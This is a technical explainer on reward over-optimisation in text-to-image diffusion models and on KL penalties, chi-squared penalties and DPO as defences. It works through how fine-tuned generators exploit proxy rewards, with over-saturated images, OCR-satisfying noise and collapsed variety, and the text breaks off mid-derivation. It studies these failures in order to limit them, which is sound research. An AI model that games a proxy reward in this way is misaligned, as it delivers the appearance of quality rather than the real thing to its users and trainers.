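# KL penalties and direct preference optimisation in diffusion models as a defence against reward over-optimisation

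## Image generators, proxy rewards and over-optimisation

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. Developers first train it on a very large set of captioned images, from which it learns to make pictures that resemble those in the set. These pictures may still differ from what users want. For example, a pretrained generator may draw three giraffes when the prompt specifies four, or misspell the name on a shop sign. Many developers therefore add a second stage of training, in which the generator makes images, an automatic procedure scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the network to make high-scoring images more likely.

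The score in this second stage is a *proxy reward*, which only approximates the quality that people would find in the picture. If training against it goes on long enough, the score can keep rising while the pictures get worse. Training past that point is *reward over-optimisation*, and the resulting behaviour is *reward hacking*. The most common defence is to penalise the generator for moving away from the *reference model*, the pretrained version it started from. The penalty is usually a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains on pairs of images that people have compared, without a separate reward model, and its loss function includes a similar restraint. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) notes that the makers of the generator Stable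 Diffusion 3 applied DPO to their large base models.

### From noise to image

A diffusion model learns to undo noise. During training, the developer takes an image $x_0$, picks a noise level $t$ between 1 and $T$, and mixes in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \bar\alpha_t\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t^2}\;\epsilon$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1, where the image is almost clean, to nearly 0, where only noise remains. The network receives $x_t$, the noise level and the prompt $c$, and predicts $\epsilon$. Its loss is the squared difference between the predicted and the actual noise. It could also predict the clean image, because the formula converts one prediction into the other. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best possible prediction of the clean image is an average over all the clean images that could have produced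 $x_t$. At high noise that average is blurry, so the model has to generate the image in steps rather than in a single prediction.

Generation starts from pure noise $x_T$. At each step the model removes part of the noise it predicts and adds a small dose of fresh noise:

$$x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta(x_t, t, c) + \sigma_t z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\mu_\theta$ is computed from the predicted noise, and $\sigma_t$ comes from a preset schedule. Early steps determine the image's layout, and later steps fill in detail. The original method, the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), typically takes 1,000 steps. Most text-to-image systems reduce the computation by running the process on a compressed version of the image.

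Every step is a draw from a Gaussian, with its centre set by the network and its width by the schedule. Anyone with the network can therefore compute the exact probability density of any single step, even though the density of the finished image, which sums over every path that could have led to it, has no closed form.

*Flow matching*, which most recent image generators use, replaces the noising schedule with a path between the image and the noise. In the common "rectified flow" version, this path is a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$, where $x_1$ is pure noise and $t$ now runs from 0 to 1. The network predicts the velocity along the line, $v = x_1 - x_0$, and generation starts from noise and follows the predicted velocity back to an image. No fresh noise is added on the way, so the same starting noise and prompt always give the same picture. This makes sampling efficient but complicates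 reinforcement learning.

### Fine-tuning on a reward

Two families of methods train a generator against a score. They differ in what they need to know about the score.

*Policy gradient* methods need only its value. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treated denoising as a multi-step decision problem, and their method goes by the name DDPO. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, arrived independently at the same framing. The state is the prompt together with the current noisy image, and the action is the next, slightly cleaner image. The reward is zero until the last step, when the finished picture gets its score $r(x_0, c)$. The gradient of the expected reward is then

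$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x_0, c) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) \right]$$

The model generates an image, the reward function scores it, and training raises the probability of every denoising step that led to it in proportion to the score. This is REINFORCE, a long-standing rule in reinforcement learning. *Pixel-wise RL on Diffusion Models* (2024) uses it because it works with any score, whereas rewards are generally not differentiable.

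Recent work mostly uses *GRPO* (group relative policy optimisation), a policy gradient method that came from language models. For each prompt the generator makes a group of images, and each image's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes images above the group average more likely and those below it less likely. If four images score 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, their advantages are about −0.58 for the first three and +1.73 for the fourth. Scores of 0.500, 0.500, 0.500 and 0.504 would give exactly the same advantages. A difference too small for any viewer to notice can therefore change the network as much as a large one. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) list this among the causes of over-optimisation in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

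GRPO also clips the ratio between the new and previous probability of each step, so that one update cannot change the model too much. The model can still drift far from the pretrained one over thousands of updates.

GRPO compares varied samples from the same prompt, but the deterministic sampler of a flow-matching model varies its output only through the starting noise. Its step probabilities also take a lot of computation. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the deterministic equation with a stochastic one. The new sampler adds noise at every step and corrects the velocity so that the distribution of partly noised images at each moment is unchanged. Each step is again Gaussian, so its probability is easy to compute. The paper also shows that training can use 10 denoising steps while the finished model keeps its usual 40. With this method, the share of GenEval test prompts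 (object counts, colours, positions) that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rendered correctly rose from 63% to 95%. Gains of that size explain why developers fine-tune on rewards despite the risk of over-optimisation.

The other family, *reward backpropagation*, needs the score's slope as well as its value. If the reward is itself a neural network, its derivatives show how each pixel would have to change to raise the score, and the chain rule carries them back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. ReFL, introduced with the ImageReward model, and DRaFT, introduced in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023), both work this way. The slope gives the generator much more information than a single number per picture, but a score that counts detected objects or compares strings of letters has no useful slope. Differentiating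 through the whole trajectory also takes a great deal of memory and can be numerically unstable, which is why Fan and colleagues chose policy gradients. A common remedy is to differentiate through only the last step or the last few.

### The rewards in use

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, sort the rewards for images into learned models and rules, and consider both imperfect. A learned *reward model* is a network trained on human judgements. Typically people see two images for one prompt and pick the better, and the training assumes that the chance of preferring image $w$ to image $l$ is

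$$P(w \succ l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c, x^w) - r(c, x^l)\big)$$

with $\sigma$ the logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry model. Only the difference between two scores enters it. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing, so the comparisons never fix what a score of, say, 1.2 means by itself. And the network has learned from a finite set of comparisons, so its scores are trustworthy only for images like those in the set.

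Rule-based rewards are more transparent. Liu and colleagues scored object counts with $1 - |N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}| / N_{\text{ref}}$, so an image with three giraffes instead of the four in the prompt earns 0.75. For text, they counted the single-letter edits needed to turn the text in the image into the text in the prompt, divided by the length of the prompt's text, and subtracted the result from 1, so one wrong letter in a five-letter word earns 0.8.

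Six rewards recur in the literature.

| Reward | What the score reflects | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | How attractive people would probably rate the image | The prompt; a handsome picture of the wrong thing scores well |
| ImageReward | Human assessments of images together with their prompts | Flaws that were rare in the images people assessed |
| PickScore | Human choices between two images for the same prompt, covering both fit and visual quality | Which of the two qualities moved the score |
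| HPS (Human Preference Score) | Human preferences again, from a different collection of judgements | The same kind of unfamiliar flaw as with ImageReward |
| GenEval checks | Whether an object detector finds the right objects, numbers, colours and positions | Style, lighting, texture and everything else the detector ignores |
| OCR accuracy | Whether text-recognition software (optical character recognition) reads the requested words | The whole picture around the words |

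All six score one image at a time. None of them registers whether a generator's hundredth picture for a prompt differs from its first.

### What reward hacking is and how it looks

He and colleagues give a formal definition. Let $J(\pi, R)$ be the average reward $R$ that a generator $\pi$ earns, let $R$ be the true reward and $\tilde R$ the proxy. The proxy is hackable with respect to the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ if

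$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R) \quad \text{for some } \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \tilde R)$$

That is, some generator that maximises the proxy reward is worse by the true standard than the model before fine-tuning.

The condition is demanding because it compares the starting point with a perfect maximiser of the proxy, which no actual training run reaches. Over-optimisation can begin well before then, when true quality has peaked and started to fall but is still above that of the reference. Nobody can compute $R$, so researchers have to judge by people's opinions or by *held-out metrics*, which are quality scores that the training did not optimise.

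Early in training, a higher proxy score mostly means a better picture. The two rewards diverge later because strong optimisation moves the generator towards images that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score depends on surface features that used to accompany quality. Wang and colleagues relate this divergence to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

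Over-optimisation is often easy to see in images. Colours become over-saturated, textures look artificial, and fine grid patterns spread over the surface. Faces lose their symmetry, and objects appear twice for no reason. Fan and colleagues also describe over-saturation in an earlier method that fine-tuned a generator by supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning, with each training image weighted by its reward. They suspected that the cause was the method's reliance on a fixed set of self-generated images.

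Rule-based rewards cause a different kind of damage, because a rule leaves most of the picture unscored. When He and colleagues trained on OCR accuracy alone, a prompt for a storefront with a name written on it gave images that fully satisfied the rule but were noisy and unrealistic, with blurred backgrounds and visual artefacts. Wang and colleagues mention another result that fully satisfies the rule, gigantic lettering laid across the scene.

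Loss of variety is harder to spot, because each picture may look fine on its own. With PickScore as the reward and no KL penalty, Liu and colleagues saw the outputs converge on a single style, and different random seeds gave nearly identical pictures. The average score is highest when every sample is the top-scoring image, so optimising the reward alone favours repeating that image. The formal definition above does not capture this failure well, because if the true reward also rates images singly, a generator that always repeats one excellent picture counts as a success. Liu and colleagues nonetheless class the collapse as reward hacking, as would most users who asked for several images and got identical ones.

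### KL divergence and the idea of the defence

The KL divergence of a distribution $p$ from a distribution $q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\log p(x) - \log q(x)\right]$$

It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. For two Gaussians with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every dimension and centres $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, it takes a very simple form. The log-ratio inside the brackets is $\big(\|x-\mu_2\|^2 - \|x-\mu_1\|^2\big)/2\sigma^2$. Averaged over draws from the first Gaussian, the spread of $x$ contributes equally to both terms and cancels, which leaves

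$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{\|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Since each denoising step is a Gaussian, comparing one step of two generators comes down to the squared distance between their predictions.

$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ generally differ, so the choice of direction determines which changes a KL penalty discourages most. Suppose a reference model produces 100 kinds of picture for a prompt, each equally often, and a fine-tuned model produces only one of them. The divergence of the fine-tuned model from the reference, $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$, is $\log 100$, about 4.6. The divergence in the opposite direction is infinite, because the fine-tuned model gives zero probability to 99 kinds of picture that the reference makes. If the fine-tuned model produces a kind of picture that the reference never makes, $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$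 becomes infinite. Real generators give a little probability to every kind of picture, so these divergences are large but finite, and the same pattern holds. Reinforcement learning normally uses $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$, which penalises new kinds of picture heavily and lost variety rather lightly. When Fan and colleagues added a KL term to supervised fine-tuning, they used the opposite direction, which they could estimate from images the pretrained model had already made.

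For the single Gaussian step above, swapping the two centres leaves the formula unchanged. The direction of the KL divergence still matters, because it determines which model's noisy images are used in the average.

Black and colleagues left over-optimisation out of their study and named it as a subject for future work. Fan and colleagues worried that a generator trained on reward alone would overfit to it and lose too much of its original skill, and they borrowed a remedy from language models: subtract from the reward a multiple of the divergence from the pretrained model. The objective becomes

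$$J_\beta(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\tilde R(x_0, c)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

where the *penalty coefficient* $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The thought behind it is that a proxy reward is most reliable on ordinary images, the kind the pretrained model already makes, so the generator should leave that region only where the gain in score pays for the departure. In *Flow-DPPO* (2026) the stated purpose is to discourage reward hacking and forgetting, while *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) mentions only the second aim, keeping the generator's general abilities. The objective has an exact optimum, the *tilted distribution*, which reweights the reference model's images by $\exp(\tilde R/\beta)$, and DPO uses the form of that optimum to learn from preference pairs directly. For a diffusion model the divergence between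 finished images is out of reach, so implementations add up the divergences of the individual denoising steps, the *path KL*, which can only overstate it.

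## What a KL penalty guarantees in theory

For a single prompt, the optimum of the penalised objective is the tilted distribution

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\tilde R(x)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{\tilde R(x)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove it, take the logarithm of $p^*$, which is $\log p_{\text{ref}} + \tilde R/\beta - \log Z$, and put it into the KL divergence of any other distribution $p$ from $p^*$:

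$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*) = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_p[\tilde R] + \log Z$$

Multiplying by $\beta$ and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_p[\tilde R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

The left side is the training objective. On the right, $\beta\log Z$ is the same for every $p$, and the last divergence is zero only when $p = p^*$, so only $p^*$ maximises the objective. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses this identity to show that training with a KL penalty amounts to moving the model towards a fixed target. The reward, the reference model and $\beta$ determine that target before training starts.

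The proof does not depend on what $x$ is. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, state the result for diffusion models on the condition that $Z$ is finite, which is true for any bounded reward. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) treats the tilted distribution as the standard target for both diffusion and flow-matching models. However, Moitra and colleagues cite a proof that for some very simple rewards no efficient algorithm can sample from the tilted distribution, even approximately, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for NP-hard problems.

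For two images $a$ and $b$, $Z$ cancels from the ratio of their probabilities:

$$\frac{p^*(a)}{p^*(b)} = e^{(\tilde R(a) - \tilde R(b))/\beta}\;\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(a)}{p_{\text{ref}}(b)}$$

He and colleagues base a selective form of the penalty on this formula, which does not include the true reward. At a given $\beta$, whether the optimum avoids exploits (images that score high on the proxy through one of its flaws) depends only on how rare they are in the reference model and how far their proxy reward exceeds that of ordinary images. An exploit becomes as common as an ordinary image when $\beta$ equals the exploit's excess reward divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the ordinary image's probability to the exploit's in the reference model. The penalty therefore protects against exploits only if they are rare enough in the reference model to offset their excess reward.

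### An example with three kinds of image

Suppose that for some prompt the reference model makes ordinary images with probability 0.9, good ones with probability 0.0999 and exploits with probability 0.0001. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 6, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1. The proxy is right about everything except one picture in ten thousand. The tilted distribution then looks like this:

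| $\beta$ | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 84% | 15% | 0.2% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 74% | 22% | 3.3% | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 0.75 | 57% | 24% | 19% | 1.37 | 0.05 | 1.38 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 4% | 91% | 5.49 | −0.87 | 8.10 |

The proxy reward rises all the way down the table. The true reward peaks near $\beta = 1$, drops below the reference model's at $\beta \approx 0.78$ and then collapses. Halving $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 turns a modestly improved generator into one that produces almost only exploits, because $\beta$ appears inside an exponential.

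Making exploits rarer in the reference model helps less than one might expect. Exploits and ordinary images are equally common at $\beta = 6/\ln 9000 \approx 0.66$. If exploits were a thousand times rarer in the reference model, this crossing point would fall only to 0.37.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the usual source for this rise and fall of true quality in language models. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites it as evidence that true performance begins to fall if the KL divergence grows too large. The table has the same shape, but it follows the exact optimum as $\beta$ falls, whereas a training run moves gradually towards the optimum for a single $\beta$.

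That difference matters for rare exploits. A policy gradient can only reinforce pictures that the generator has made, and this reference model makes on average one exploit in 10,000 samples. A short run might never produce one, so it could look safe at a value of $\beta$ whose optimum is very bad.

### How far true quality can move

A limit on the KL divergence also limits how much the true reward can change, whatever the proxy is. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of images. Pinsker's inequality, a textbook result, bounds it by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. If the true reward always lies in an interval of width $W$, then

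$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{p}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[R]\,\big| \;\le\; W\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})}$$

If quality is scored from 0 to 1, a KL of 0.02 guarantees that the average score changes by at most 0.1. The path KL is an upper bound on this KL, so a path KL of 0.02 gives the same guarantee.

The bound is vacuous once the KL reaches 2, because it then allows a change as large as the whole scale. It can become vacuous sooner. If the reference model's average is halfway up the scale, it can fall by at most half the scale, and the bound already allows a fall that large at a KL of 0.5. A generator that shrinks from 100 kinds of picture to one has a KL of about 4.6, which is far too large for the bound to be useful.

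Even where it applies, the bound is loose. In the example at $\beta = 1$, it allows the true reward to change by up to 0.68 in either direction, while the actual change is a gain of 0.09. The bound is also symmetric, so a KL small enough to rule out a large drop in true reward also rules out a large gain. Pinsker's inequality holds for diffusion models, as it does for any distributions, but it gives a useful guarantee only when fine-tuning is very light.

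### Reward gain and reward error

At the tilted optimum, exact formulas can replace the bound. Solving the definition of $p^*$ for the reward gives $\tilde R = \beta\,(\log p^* - \log p_{\text{ref}} + \log Z)$. Averaging this under $p^*$ and subtracting its average under the reference model removes $\log Z$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\tilde R] - \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[\tilde R] = \beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}}\|\,p^*)\big]$$

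The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is the achievable reward gain. In the example at $\beta = 1$, the two divergences are 0.23 and 0.09, and the proxy reward rises by their sum, 0.32.

Earlier work had put the gain in reward at roughly the square root of the KL. Monteiro Paes and colleagues present their exact formula as disproving that scaling, but the two agree when the reference model's rewards follow a normal distribution. In that case the formula gives a gain of $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The square-root rule fails for other reward distributions, including ones with a few very high scores.

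Their second formula bears more directly on reward hacking, because it gives the change in the true reward after optimisation against the proxy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[R] = \mathrm{Cov}_{p_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(R,\; \frac{e^{\tilde R/\beta}}{Z}\right)$$

The fine-tuned model's average true reward falls below the reference model's exactly when this covariance is negative. When $\beta$ is large, the exponential is nearly linear, so a positive correlation between proxy and true reward is enough to make the covariance positive. When $\beta$ is small, the covariance depends mostly on the few images with the highest proxy scores.

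Both quantities in the covariance depend only on the reference model, so developers could in principle estimate the covariance before fine-tuning by rating a sample of the pretrained generator's pictures. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that a few thousand samples per prompt were enough in their experiments, but that convergence slows as $\beta$ shrinks. The three-image example is a hard case because 10,000 samples have about a 37% chance of containing no exploit, which would make the forecast far too optimistic.

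They also bound the true reward lost by optimising a proxy instead. For bounded rewards, this loss is at most a constant times the true reward's standard deviation times the proxy's root-mean-square error, both measured on the reference model's outputs. The constant depends on $\beta$, and most of the danger comes from that dependence. In the example, the proxy's root-mean-square error is only 0.07. At $\beta = 1$, a constant of about 2 is enough to bound the loss, but at $\beta = 0.5$ the constant has to be at least 63. So a reward model can be accurate on nearly everything the pretrained generator makes and still be a poor guide for strong optimisation.

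Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested their formulas on language models, using a summarisation task and a safety task. Best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one, came close to the theoretical limit at every KL. PPO, an older policy gradient method, and GRPO both achieved much less reward for the same KL. If the same holds for image generators, a model trained with GRPO may drift far from the reference without getting close to the tilted distribution, so the formulas for the optimum would describe it only loosely.

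### Chi-squared divergence instead of KL

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, ask what a designer can know about a proxy before optimising it. Their answer is its correlation with the true reward on the reference model's behaviour. They define a usable proxy as one with a positive correlation $r$. From this premise they derive a guarantee that depends on the chi-squared divergence:

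$$\chi^2(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

The reasoning is short when applied to finished images. Rescale both rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference model, and split the proxy into $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a leftover error that is uncorrelated with it. Moving from $p_{\text{ref}}$ to $p$ can raise the average of that error by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Whatever proxy gain the error cannot account for must come from the true reward:

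$$\frac{\text{true gain}}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\text{proxy gain}}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Unlike Pinsker's inequality, this can guarantee an improvement. In the three-image example the correlation is 0.97, and at $\beta = 1$ the inequality promises a true gain of at least 0.090, when the actual gain is 0.091. (With only three kinds of image, the error has few directions to vary in, so the bound is unusually tight.)

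A chi-squared penalty also changes the optimum. As long as no probability would become negative, the best distribution multiplies each reference probability by $1 + (\tilde R(x) - \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[\tilde R])/2\beta$, so an image's weight grows linearly with its reward rather than exponentially. In the example with three kinds of image, a chi-squared penalty with $\beta = 0.05$ gives an optimum where 99.4% of samples are good images, 0.6% are exploits, and the mean true reward is 0.99. With a KL penalty, no value of $\beta$ gives an optimum with a mean true reward above 0.2. The advantage depends on exploits being rare and only moderately overrated, since an exploit with a proxy reward in the thousands would dominate a linear reweighting too.

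The weak point is that a designer has to estimate the correlation $r$ between proxy and true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates the recommended penalty strength as $\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$. In the example, only about one in ten samples of 1,000 images from the reference model contains an exploit. In the other samples, proxy and true reward agree perfectly, so the estimated correlation is 1 and the recommended penalty is zero.

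Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method on simulated traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and a language model trained on human feedback. They compared chi-squared with KL divergence. They also compared penalising divergence only in the choices a system makes in each situation with penalising it in the situations the system reaches as well. Penalising both gave better true reward in every environment. Chi-squared was less sensitive to the penalty coefficient and often scored higher than KL. For an image generator, which they did not test, their preferred version would compare which partly denoised images the two models reach, as well as what each model does next.

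### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Every result so far assumes that $Z$ is finite or that some reward has a bounded range or variance. Kwa and colleagues examine proxies without these limits. They write the proxy as the true reward plus an error and ask how often the error is extremely large under the reference model. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly, as $t$ grows, than any exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a > 0$.

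Their central construction takes all outputs whose proxy reward exceeds some large $t$ and raises their total probability to $c/t$. Each is worth at least $t$, so the average proxy reward rises by about $c$. If the reference model produced them with probability $q(t)$, the KL cost is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{q(t)}$$

With an exponential tail, $q(t) = e^{-t}$, this KL divergence approaches $c$ as $t$ grows, but with a heavy tail it approaches zero. If $q(t) = t^{-3}$, choosing $t$ = 1,000,000 raises the average reward by 10 at a KL of about 0.0003. A generator could therefore reach any average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL from the reference. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average would barely change. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", although it means that the pictures fail to improve, not that they get worse. With a heavy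 tail, $Z$ is also infinite for every $\beta$, so the tilted distribution does not exist and the objective has no maximum.

The theorem applies to sequences of choices in which each choice determines the next state and only the final state receives a reward. Kwa and colleagues had language models in mind, but denoising also fits this description, and they note that the proof extends to continuous choices. The theorem therefore formally covers diffusion models, though image rewards may or may not meet its premise.

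GenEval scores and OCR accuracy both lie between 0 and 1, so neither can have a heavy tail. Pinsker's inequality then applies to the proxy as well as to the true reward, and a KL of 0.0003 can change either average score by little more than 0.01. Kwa and colleagues list bounded rewards as a way to prevent the heavy-tail problem, but warn that clipping a reward can discard differences that matter. Bounded rewards can still be hacked, as in the three-image example, where the proxy reward never exceeds 6.

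Learned reward models are harder to classify. Their inputs are finite, so their scores are technically bounded too, but Kwa and colleagues count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and follows a heavy-tailed curve over its range. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with two language reward models, and used one of the models to score another 16,000 sequences from a chat model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal. They also searched directly for sequences with extreme scores. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have added about 13 units of KL and raised the reward by two or three hundredths. They did not test PickScore, ImageReward or any other image reward model.

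If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, the optimum's true reward grows without limit as $\beta$ falls towards zero, provided that true reward has no upper limit. Gao and colleagues, however, saw true performance fall. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because errors are not independent of quality, since outputs with large errors also tend to have features people dislike. Over-saturated images are a plausible visual parallel, because the strong colours that raise the score are also the defect.

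### When the optimum itself lacks variety

Even with a flawless proxy, the pictures can become repetitive. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the optimum of the usual objective often has this problem. Take two images that the reference model makes equally often and whose rewards differ by 0.1. With $\beta = 0.001$, a common setting in language-model training, the ratio formula makes the higher-scoring image more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. A model trained to this optimum would make essentially one kind of picture, even though the optimisation had succeeded. The value of $\beta$ matters only relative to the scale of the rewards, so 0.001 is not dangerous for every reward.

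If two images have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model at every $\beta$, so any imbalance in the pretrained model remains. When both reward and reference probability differ, $\beta$ determines which image is more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues built a small test with two high-reward regions, one with reward 1.0 and the other with reward 0.75 but more probability in the reference. The formula predicts that the more likely region changes at $\beta \approx 0.132$, and in the trained model it changed between 0.15 and 0.10.

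*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, under a KL penalty, every output the reference model can produce keeps a probability above zero. This appears to rule out mode collapse, but the probability could be $10^{-43}$, which is too small for any user to ever see that output. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximising average reward, which the KL term only counteracts. The two accounts agree on what happens as $\beta$ shrinks but differ on the remedy. The 2026 paper divides each output's reward by that output's current probability, so that the penalty no longer has to prevent collapse.

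Reversing the KL divergence does not solve the problem either. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}}\|\,p)$ has a different optimum, $\beta\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)/(\Lambda - \tilde R(x))$, where the constant $\Lambda$ exceeds the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to 1. This optimum can be just as concentrated, and it also resists exploits poorly. In the three-image example at $\beta = 1$, 83% of samples are exploits under this penalty, compared with 3.3% under the usual one.

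With pass-or-fail rewards, training can reach a different result from the KL-penalised optimum. As $\beta$ approaches zero, that optimum, the tilted distribution, becomes the reference model with all failing images removed. The proportions among passing images stay the same, so if 1% of them were exploits before, 1% are exploits after. This is close to ideal, and it cannot explain the noisy pictures that He and colleagues got from OCR training, unless the text-recognition software gave those pictures higher partial scores. Without a penalty, all distributions over top-scoring images maximise the objective equally, and training may settle on any of them.

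A small penalty may not repair this. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a network that cannot represent the filtered distribution exactly. As $\beta$ shrinks, the pass rate dominates the objective. If the network can approach a perfect pass rate only by repeating a few safe outputs, the paper predicts qualitatively that training will push it to do so, leaving less variety than a larger $\beta$ would.

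GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward instead. Their method gives a bonus to outputs above a quality threshold. The bonus is larger for outputs that the reference model rarely makes, so that all outputs above the threshold become equally likely at the optimum. In tests on language models and molecule-design models, the method made outputs more varied without reducing their quality. A diffusion version would have to approximate the reference model's probability for each finished image.

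The trade-off between reward and variety appears in a small diffusion model. He and colleagues trained a three-layer network on a mixture of Gaussian clusters, then fine-tuned it with DDPO towards several separate high-reward regions. The reward barely rose when $\beta$ was large, and the samples collapsed onto a few of the regions when it was small.

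## How the penalty is computed for a diffusion model

The KL term in the objective compares two distributions over finished images, so computing it requires the probability density that each model gives to an image. For a diffusion model, that density is an integral over every sequence of noisy images that could have led to the picture:

$$p_\theta(x_0 \mid c) = \int p_\theta(x_T, x_{T-1}, \dots, x_0 \mid c)\; dx_1 \cdots dx_T$$

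Stable Diffusion 1.5 works on a compressed image with 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 coordinates, so with 50 denoising steps the integral runs over 819,200 dimensions. No numerical method can cover a space that large. Language models don't have this problem because the finished text is the whole sequence of choices. For diffusion models, Fan and colleagues penalised the path KL instead.

### Why the path KL is an upper bound

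A path is the full sequence $x_T, \dots, x_0$ from pure noise to finished image. Its probability factors in two ways, and comparing the two factorisations proves the bound.

Start from the image. The probability of a path is the probability of its final image times the probability of the earlier noisy images given that final image. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the KL between paths splits in two:

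$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{0:T})\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T})\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_0)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{x_0 \sim p_\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\big)\Big]$$

The last term is an average of KL divergences, so it cannot be negative. The path KL is therefore at least as large as the KL between images.

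Now start from the noise. Each step depends only on the current noisy image, so the probability of a path is the probability of its starting noise times the probability of each step. Both models draw the starting noise from the same Gaussian, which cancels from the ratio. What remains is

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T})} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}$$

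Averaging each term over $x_{t-1}$ gives the KL divergence of one step. Together, the two factorings give

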